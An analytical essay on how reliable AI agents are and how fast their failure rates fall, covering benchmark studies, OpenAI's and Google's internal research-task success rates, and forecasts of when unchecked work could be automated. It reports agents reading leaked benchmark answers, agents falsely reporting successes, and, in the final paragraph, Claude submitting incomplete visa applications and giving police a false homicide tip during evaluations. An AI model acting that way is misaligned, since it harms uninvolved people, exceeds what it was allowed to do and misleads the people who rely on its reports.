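Agents have not become much better at telling which of their own runs failed. The group measures this with *discrimination*, which is how often an agent was more confident about a successful run than about a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

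| Models | Discrimination on GAIA | Discrimination on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 0.80 to 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 0.75 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 0.77 to 0.57 | 0.53 to 0.52 |

Rabanser and colleagues report a general improvement on τ-bench, except in Google's models. If an agent is about as confident when it fails as when it succeeds, a user can't raise the success rate much by handing low-confidence tasks to a person.

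Agents broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the rules include checking a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. The least accurate agent broke at least one rule in about two-thirds of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 14% of its runs (11 runs) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3% (two runs). That is a gain of about 0.7 of a nine in 13 months, although the counts are small. GPT-5.5 broke rules in one more run than GPT-5.2. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

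To test robustness to wording, the group had GPT-4o rewrite each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% of its GAIA accuracy, compared with 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the newer model's failure rate rose proportionally more, by almost half (from 21% to 30%), compared with about a quarter for the older one (from 53% to 68%). Some rewrites may also have changed the task. In one of the paper's examples, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, a customer with three checked bags becomes one with three bags in total.

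Nearly every agent scored close to 1 for coping with tool faults, though GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 on GAIA. The test was probably too easy to tell good agents apart. It triggered a fault, such as a timeout, on 20% of tool calls. But according to the published pseudocode, the testing software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. That would leave 10.5% of faults unresolved, so an agent would see an error on about one call in 48.

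### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Other parts penalise an agent for taking different steps or costing different amounts from run to run, which matters for audits and budgets but not for whether the task gets done. An agent that never failed, but whose steps and costs varied as much as GPT-5.5's do on GAIA, would score at most 0.91.

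The score also can't go above 1, so the same proportional improvement looks smaller as the score nears 1. It is fairer to compare the fall in the failure rate with the fall in the score's distance from 1.

| Models | GAIA: cut in failure rate | GAIA: cut in distance from 1 | τ-bench: cut in failure rate | τ-bench: cut in distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 44% | 25% | 48% | 42% |
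| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 50% | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 61% | 38% | 53% | 50% |

On GAIA, reliability still lags well behind accuracy. The gap is much smaller on τ-bench, and for the Flash models it almost disappears. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open web does.

Some of the remaining gains in the score are a by-product of accuracy. The overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. An agent that gave its average success rate as its confidence on every task would score 0.75 on predictability if it solved half the tasks and 0.84 if it solved 80%, even if it could not tell which tasks it would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 on GAIA, but would have scored 0.82 by giving its average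 success rate, 76%, as its confidence every time.

The study also used only one *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) for each benchmark. According to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)*, that model solved 68% of GAIA tasks with the group's own general-purpose scaffold and 25% with another. Some of the higher score may have come from leaked answers. When the group audited its scaffold for the final paper, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that host copies of GAIA. A missing import had also made every task with an Excel file fail, so some tasks seemed hard only because of a fault in the scaffold. The group fixed these problems for the current results.

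Another objection is that measuring reliability separately from accuracy is redundant, because a model that always succeeds is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but reply that today's models are far from perfect and that new benchmarks will keep getting harder. They add that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

That reply works at 80% accuracy but becomes weaker with each nine. Outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so above 99% the score hardly distinguishes one agent from another. The objection doesn't apply to robustness. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on the original wording and keeps 99% of that accuracy on other wordings has a high robustness score of 0.99, even though rewording roughly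 doubles its failure rate, from 1% to 2%.

### Other studies with repeated runs

Studies of other agents and tasks also found that agents get the same result every time on most tasks. Results were mixed in 22.5% of the sets of three runs in Lee's Toolathlon data and about 17% of the sets of runs in METR's. The share ranges from 15% to 38% for the six agents on τ-bench, and from 28% to 48% for 12 agents in Princeton's older *Consistency on GAIA* results, which used the first formula. These shares aren't directly comparable, because more runs per task give an agent more chances to produce a mixed result.

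OpenAI tested how much repeated attempts help deep research, its web-research agent, on GAIA. Steel.dev, which compiles benchmark results, lists a success rate of 67.4% for one attempt and 72.6% when the agent used agreement among 64 attempts. The failure rate therefore fell from 32.6% to 27.4%, a reduction of about a sixth, or less than a tenth of a nine.

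## Success rates on real research work inside AI laboratories

Benchmarks such as GAIA and τ-bench give every agent the same tasks and check the results against a fixed answer. Much research work can't be checked this way. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning a small language model differs from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish how often agents succeed on tasks that their own research staff give them. OpenAI's figures span several months, so they also show a trend.

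### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's first report, from September, covers coding-agent sessions from January to July 2026 by members of its research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, left out those with an uncertain outcome, and dropped any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

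The sample contains only what people chose to hand over. High-level planning, for instance, accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

September's successes also include tasks in which a person intervened. This happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November report gives the share of tasks that agents finish on their own, so combining the two series would understate the progress.

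| Time a person would need | Success, March 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Halving time of the failure rate | Time per nine, from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 14 months | 15 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 17 months | 13 months |

The last two columns extrapolate the same results in two ways and give different times per nine. On the shorter tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54%. If it kept halving every 14 months, each nine would take 45 months, three times as long as the log-odds estimate. On the longer tasks, the failure rate fell from 87% to 65%, which gives 55 months per nine by failure rate and 13 by log-odds. The estimates differ because progress at low success rates counts for more in log-odds. Going from 13% to 35% success multiplies the odds of success by 3.6 but removes only a quarter of the failures.

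Over seven months, success rose by 0.15 of a nine on the shorter tasks and 0.13 on the longer ones. Neither pace can be safely extrapolated to 99% success, because two measurements fit a curve where the failure rate levels off above zero as well as one where it keeps falling. There are also reasons to expect it to level off. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete, success can't pass 90%. If the classifier misjudges one task in ten in each direction, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time will score 89%.

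### Success depends on the kind of work

OpenAI's November report gives success rates by task. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
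| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

Success rates differ less between broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

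The tasks agents do worst will determine when their average success rate reaches its next nine. An equal mix of the five tasks in the table would have a 48% success rate. If agents became perfect at monitoring and technical questions but improved at nothing else, the rate would rise only to 58%.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used the laboratories' figures to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents had automated some parts of it.

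Naam adjusted his figure for OpenAI above what the company's charts show, because researchers may give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools can fail. For example, if such problems ruin one task in ten, an agent that would succeed on 80% of sound tasks will show a success rate of 72%, so the adjusted 80% horizon is the task length at which the chart shows 72%. Naam says that uncertainty about the size of the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The adjustment makes sense for judging the model, but someone who needs the work done still has an unfinished task when a tool breaks.

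He then compared these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and among the models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point increase. This method gives an estimate of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure.

Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's staff know their own systems. Naam acknowledges that an expert might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's recorded time. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gaps are 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings of the horizon. The benchmark side of the comparison is also extrapolated, since METR's highest published 80% horizon is about three hours.

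Naam also notes that exponential growth soon closes a gap of fixed size, since even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicted, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. For each month, the table below uses a curve of METR's form that passes through the success rates at the two task lengths, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

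| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

These figures support Naam on both the length of the 80% horizon and its slow growth. The gap between METR's two horizons also widened in late 2025, though this was largely an artefact of the fitted curve.

The check has a similar weakness. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and would have doubled in about six months. A result from 50 sessions, the minimum in OpenAI's September charts, has a standard error of seven percentage points. Slow growth in the 80% horizon is plausible, but these two rates alone can't establish it. Success rates on tasks of five to 30 minutes would be much better evidence.

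### Changes in the tasks people delegate

The tasks researchers give agents change over time. As researchers learn what a new model can do, they may give it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also learn which tasks to do themselves, which would make the model look better than it is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's task mix changed, and that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the gains.

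Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for changes in the work that staff delegate. A shift from one-hour to four-hour tasks doesn't lower the success rate for either length, but the kind of work within each length can still change. According to OpenAI's September report, delegation of higher-level work became more common, which would tend to lower success. The report also shows notable growth, by volume of text, in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two tasks with the highest success rates in November.

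Such a shift could have a large effect. Suppose that agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks throughout the period. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the model. That is nearly the whole gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. This is an extreme case, and better models probably contributed something, since OpenAI released several in those months. OpenAI could show how much they contributed by rerunning March's requests on October's model, or by publishing the trend with the share of each kind of work held constant.

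### Who judges the work

The classifier can err in either direction, but some evidence suggests that it overcounts successes. According to TechRadar, tasks that agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Researchers also complained to OpenAI about "AI slop". The classifier may count a flawed result as a success if its only evidence is that the code ran and the researcher moved on.

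As The Rundown AI noted, the September charts are more doubtful because they leave out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI didn't say how many it dropped. If a fifth of all tasks had an uncertain outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, their success rate over all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, a range almost as wide as the whole improvement since March.

### More spending on agents

Researchers also used far more computing power during these months. The median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), agents ran 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May.

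If the increased spending paid only for more tasks, it didn't affect the success rate. If agents also worked longer on each task or made several attempts at it, some of the gain in the success rate came from compute and would slow once spending levelled off. OpenAI's running times don't distinguish between these two cases.

More agents could also speed up progress, which would bring the next nine sooner even if it took as much work as the last. Anthropic, which publishes less detail, says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude made some of the ratings behind the figure. It measures how much of the work Claude does, so it can rise even if Claude fails just as often.

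In an assessment of Anthropic published in November, METR looked at whether AI assistance had sped up progress. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's benchmark results were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

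### What real work adds to the benchmarks

Agents are much less reliable on real work than on METR's tasks of the same nominal length. Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure length explain some of the gap, but a researcher with a three-hour job still gets the lower success rate.

The pace is harder to judge. On tasks of two to eight hours, OpenAI's log-odds figures of 13 and 15 months per nine are close to the 14 months from METR's benchmark data on similar assumptions. The gain looks much smaller on short tasks, which are closest to high reliability. The curves used to check Naam's claim give a failure rate on 15-minute tasks of 23% in March and 19% in October. At that pace in log-odds, a nine would take nearly six years, although the same three-point change in one result would shorten that to about two.

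Neither kind of measurement covers work whose success nobody can judge quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on such work. Researchers chose two unpublished AI papers, asked their authors to write down the main research questions, and gave those questions to leading agents with thousands of dollars of computing credit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports that the agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

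Researchers value agents despite their low reliability. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer's help and a model from 2024. Researchers can check an agent's work and take over when it fails, so a tool that fails on half of its longer tasks can still save them time. The same tool would be too unreliable for jobs where nobody checks the result.

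## What each path implies for when AI can do work that needs high reliability

How long a job that nobody checks has to wait for AI depends on the system's present success rate, the rate the work requires and the time per nine. If the failure rate keeps falling steadily,

months to wait = time per nine × log₁₀(present failure rate ÷ allowed failure rate)

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a system succeeds on 80% of a defined set of tasks, up from 60% six months earlier. Its failure rate has halved, from 40% to 20%, a pace of 20 months per nine. At that pace, reaching 99% would take 26 months from January 2027, because cutting the failure rate twentyfold, to 1%, is an improvement of 1.3 nines. Reaching 99.9% would take 2.3 nines, or 46 months from the same date.

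| Path from 80% success in January 2027 | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline, 12 months per nine | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| Steady decline, 20 months per nine | March 2029 | November 2030 |
| Steady decline, 36 months per nine | November 2030 | November 2033 |
| Power law, with time counted from January 2025 | December 2031 | January 2043 |
| Decline to a 2% floor | Never | Never |

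The power law and the curve with a floor pass through the same two measurements as the 20-month line. The failure rate halved as the elapsed time grew from 18 months to 24, which gives the power law an exponent of about 2.4. To cut the failure rate twentyfold, the elapsed time must then grow to 20^(1/2.4), or about 3.5, times its starting value. A 200-fold cut requires it to grow to about nine times that value.

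### Which input moves the date most

The next table starts from the 20-month case, in which 99.9% is 46 months away, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Present success rate | 90% or 70% | 40 or 50 |
| Required success rate | 99% or 99.99% | 26 or 66 |
| Time per nine | 12 or 36 months | 28 or 83 |
| Path | Power law or 2% floor | 193 or never |

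The path matters most, and it's the input we can learn least about from early data. With the 2% floor, the system reaches 95% success after 14 months, only two months later than on the steady path. On the power-law path, it reaches 99.9% in 2034 if we count from January 2023 and in 2226 if we count from January 2026, though both curves fit the two measurements exactly.

A floor on the failure rate causes much less delay if it also falls. If the 2% floor halved once a year while other failures kept falling as fast as before, the system would reach 99% reliability after about 28 months and 99.9% after about 55, compared with 26 and 46 on the steady path.

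The forecast date also depends on whether we extend the trend in the failure rate or in the log-odds. For OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks, extending the log-odds trend predicts 99% reliability in mid-2029, while extending the failure-rate trend predicts it in 2033.

### Forecasters who expect a long wait

Karpathy said Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which is 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, a system with 80% success would reach 99.9% in about four to six years, much less than the decade he estimated for agents on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The rest of his decade is for closing gaps other than reliability. He meant agents that could work something like an employee or intern, and he thought current systems couldn't do that partly because they don't keep learning on the job.

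He has since changed his mind about coding. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He said the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence, but anyone whose code matters should "watch them like a hawk", because they now made subtle conceptual mistakes instead of syntax errors. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* adds that he still thinks they need human judgment and oversight. This fits his original rule, which he limited to work where failure has serious consequences. Agents became useful to him years before his rule implies they could work unsupervised.

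Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a further delay after a system becomes reliable enough. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI use in safety-critical work lags decades behind the best available methods, because organisations have to change how they work and tests don't anticipate every condition a system will meet. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

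A clinic that checks ten cases a day needs 300 days to collect the 3,000 straight successes that demonstrate 99.9% reliability, so a delay of decades would have to come mostly from law, training and habit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these slow adoption that much, the time AI takes to gain each nine hardly affects when hospitals rely on it.

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, as developers become unable to keep increasing compute as fast as they have been. If each nine takes 20 months through 2027 and 40 months after that, the system reaches 99% in May 2030 instead of March 2029, and 99.9% in September 2033 instead of November 2030. Doubling the time per nine is about what would follow if METR's time horizons went back from doubling every three and a half months to every seven. The slowdown delays 99.9% more than 99% because most of the nines needed to reach 99.9%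 come after 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The evidence for a shorter wait comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

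If the log-odds of success rise in step with the capability index that METR used, a speed-up in the index's growth shortens the time per nine by the same factor. Lorica reports that METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times in its main analysis, but that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The table applies these factors to a pace of 20 months per nine.

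| Speed-up | Months per nine | Months from 80% to 99% | Months from 80% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| 1.4 | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| 1.9 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| 2.9 | 7 | 9 | 16 |

This adjustment is right only for a time per nine measured before the speed-up began in late 2025. OpenAI's published success rates for March to October 2026 come from a period when its agents were already helping its researchers, so halving the times per nine calculated from them could count the same acceleration twice. The index also measures clearly defined tasks. On the GAIA benchmark, the rate at which Google's models slipped on tasks they could otherwise do halved only about every 16 months, and nothing in METR's public findings shows that this decline has sped up.

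Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking much of the reasoning. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the report "missing too much", and notes that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

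### Whether the speed-up will compound

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. With some uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
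2. Better software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't grow faster, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Each discovery takes more work than the last, so keeping up the faster pace for months requires a larger increase still. She guesses about tenfold.

Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model gave a similar figure. They said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. But these numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken otherwise. The second step is also sensitive to its assumption, because if experiment compute matters more than labour, the same software speed-up would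 require an even larger increase in labour.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, since better models speed up the work on their successors. Suppose each nine takes half as long as the one before, starting at 20 months. The system then reaches 99% in 23 months, instead of 26 at a constant pace, and 99.9% in 31 months instead of 46. Compounding makes little difference to the first target because most of the wait comes before the pace has changed much. The assumption must fail at some point, since it would give the system unlimited nines within 40 months. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and it wasn't confident.

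### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The group now thinks a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.

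One of their methods, adjusting the existing model to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's published levels of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why the old model was wrong as highly preliminary. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a somewhat lower than 50% chance that such a system will arrive in 2027.

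None of these forecasts measures reliability in nines. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an *automated coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. It accounted for reliability by requiring the AI to complete tasks of a certain length 80% of the time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task length he required from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that judgment makes the predicted date about six months earlier. The model also assumes that a company would rely on AI engineers that fail one in five very long tasks.

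By August the group had come to doubt this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. That measure partly reflects reliability, since time people spend finding and fixing an agent's mistakes lowers the speed-up. We can learn little from it about work in which nobody would catch the mistakes. Naam objects that such forecasts also assume much longer horizons than laboratories see in their own work.

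### How much reliability a job needs

METR notes that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more. Others are worth handing over to AI at much lower rates. The rate a task needs depends on how much effort it takes to check the work and what happens if nobody checks it.

Suppose a task takes a person H hours and checking an AI's attempt takes c hours. If the check always catches a failure and the person then does the task from scratch, delegating takes c + f × H hours on average, where f is the failure rate. Delegating saves time whenever the success rate is above c/H. If nobody checks, and a failure does damage equivalent to L hours of work, delegating is worthwhile only when f is below H/L. The figures in this table are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the AI and the time it takes to write instructions.

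| Work | Time a person needs | Time to check | Damage from a missed failure | Success rate needed | Date at 20 months per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with automatic tests | 2 hours | 12 minutes | – | 10% | Already reached |
| A summary that someone verifies | 2 hours | 1 hour | – | 50% | Already reached |
| Booking appointments, unchecked | 6 minutes | – | 5 hours | 98% | September 2028 |
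| Issuing refunds, unchecked | 6 minutes | – | 100 hours | 99.9% | November 2030 |

Without checks, each tenfold increase in the damage requires one more nine, which takes another 20 months. Slow progress through the nines therefore adds years to the wait for the last two jobs but not for the first two.

People make mistakes too, which lowers the reliability AI needs. If the clerk who now issues refunds gets one in 200 wrong, the AI's extra failures only have to cost less than the clerk's time. The AI can then fail 0.6% of the time instead of 0.1%, which moves the date from November 2030 to July 2029. However, organisations often hold machines to a stricter standard than the people they replace, partly because one faulty model can make the same mistake for thousands of customers in a day.

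A human reviewer who catches nine in ten failures adds a nine of reliability, but reviewing takes time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which programmers using coding agents wrote more code but didn't ship more software, because human review absorbed the gains. If an engineer spends 60% of their time writing code and 40% reviewing it, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would make them at most 2.5 times as productive. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, says that an AI that needs half as many interventions doesn't halve the human work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

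### Automating research with unreliable agents

Some people argue that AI research can be automated without many nines, because a failed experiment does little harm and the results show whether it worked. The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports this. If each attempt can be checked easily and without error, an agent with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the average from 2 attempts to 1.11, but going from 90% to 99% cuts it by only 9%, and going from 99% to 99.9% cuts it by less than 1%.

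Agents already do far better on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that write their own tests and keep changing a program until it passes. One bad decision seldom ruins the result, because the next round of tests exposes it. The post estimates that models available in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon about 20 times as long on software tasks of this kind that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. On two large software projects, the writer's agents did what looked like three to twelve months' worth of useful human work, though the code was low quality.

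Redwood Research expected the 90% horizon to remain much shorter, predicting that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks but a 90% horizon of hours or days. METR's own set of tasks shows a similar gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone who can recognise a correct solution could use the model on up to 14 of those tasks, but otherwise they could trust it with only four.

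Most AI research isn't so easy to check, though. Redwood Research's examples of easily checked work include writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment, building internal tools and tuning prompts against a good benchmark. Changes to a full-scale training run are harder to check because finding out whether one works can take an expensive run. Other research takes judgment to choose an idea or interpret a result. When the writer set agents to improve a system that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at deciding which ideas to pursue.

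A result can also look like a success when it isn't. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work, and find all 50. If they also wrongly report success on 5% of the other 950, they add about 48 false discoveries, so nearly half of what they report is wrong. For 95% of their reports to be true, the false-report rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, an improvement of about one and a quarter nines. So agents with few nines can attempt research, but whatever checks their results needs more.

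In research, repeating experiments can substitute for some of those nines. Rerunning the 98 apparent successes takes only about 10% more experiments. If the second run's mistakes are independent of the first's, only two or three false discoveries are left, and 95% of the remaining reports are true. Rerunning doesn't catch a flawed method that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as testing a model on data that leaked into its training set.

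METR's findings suggest that a laboratory can benefit from AI before agents are reliable. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, and METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Full automation is harder because nobody is left to catch mistakes or choose between ideas. Redwood Research's writer put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, and thought AI judgment as good as the best human researchers' was at least several years away if progress continued at its early-2026 pace.

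Failures in research can also be serious. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use (The Verge, via AI Forecast Ledger). Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet.
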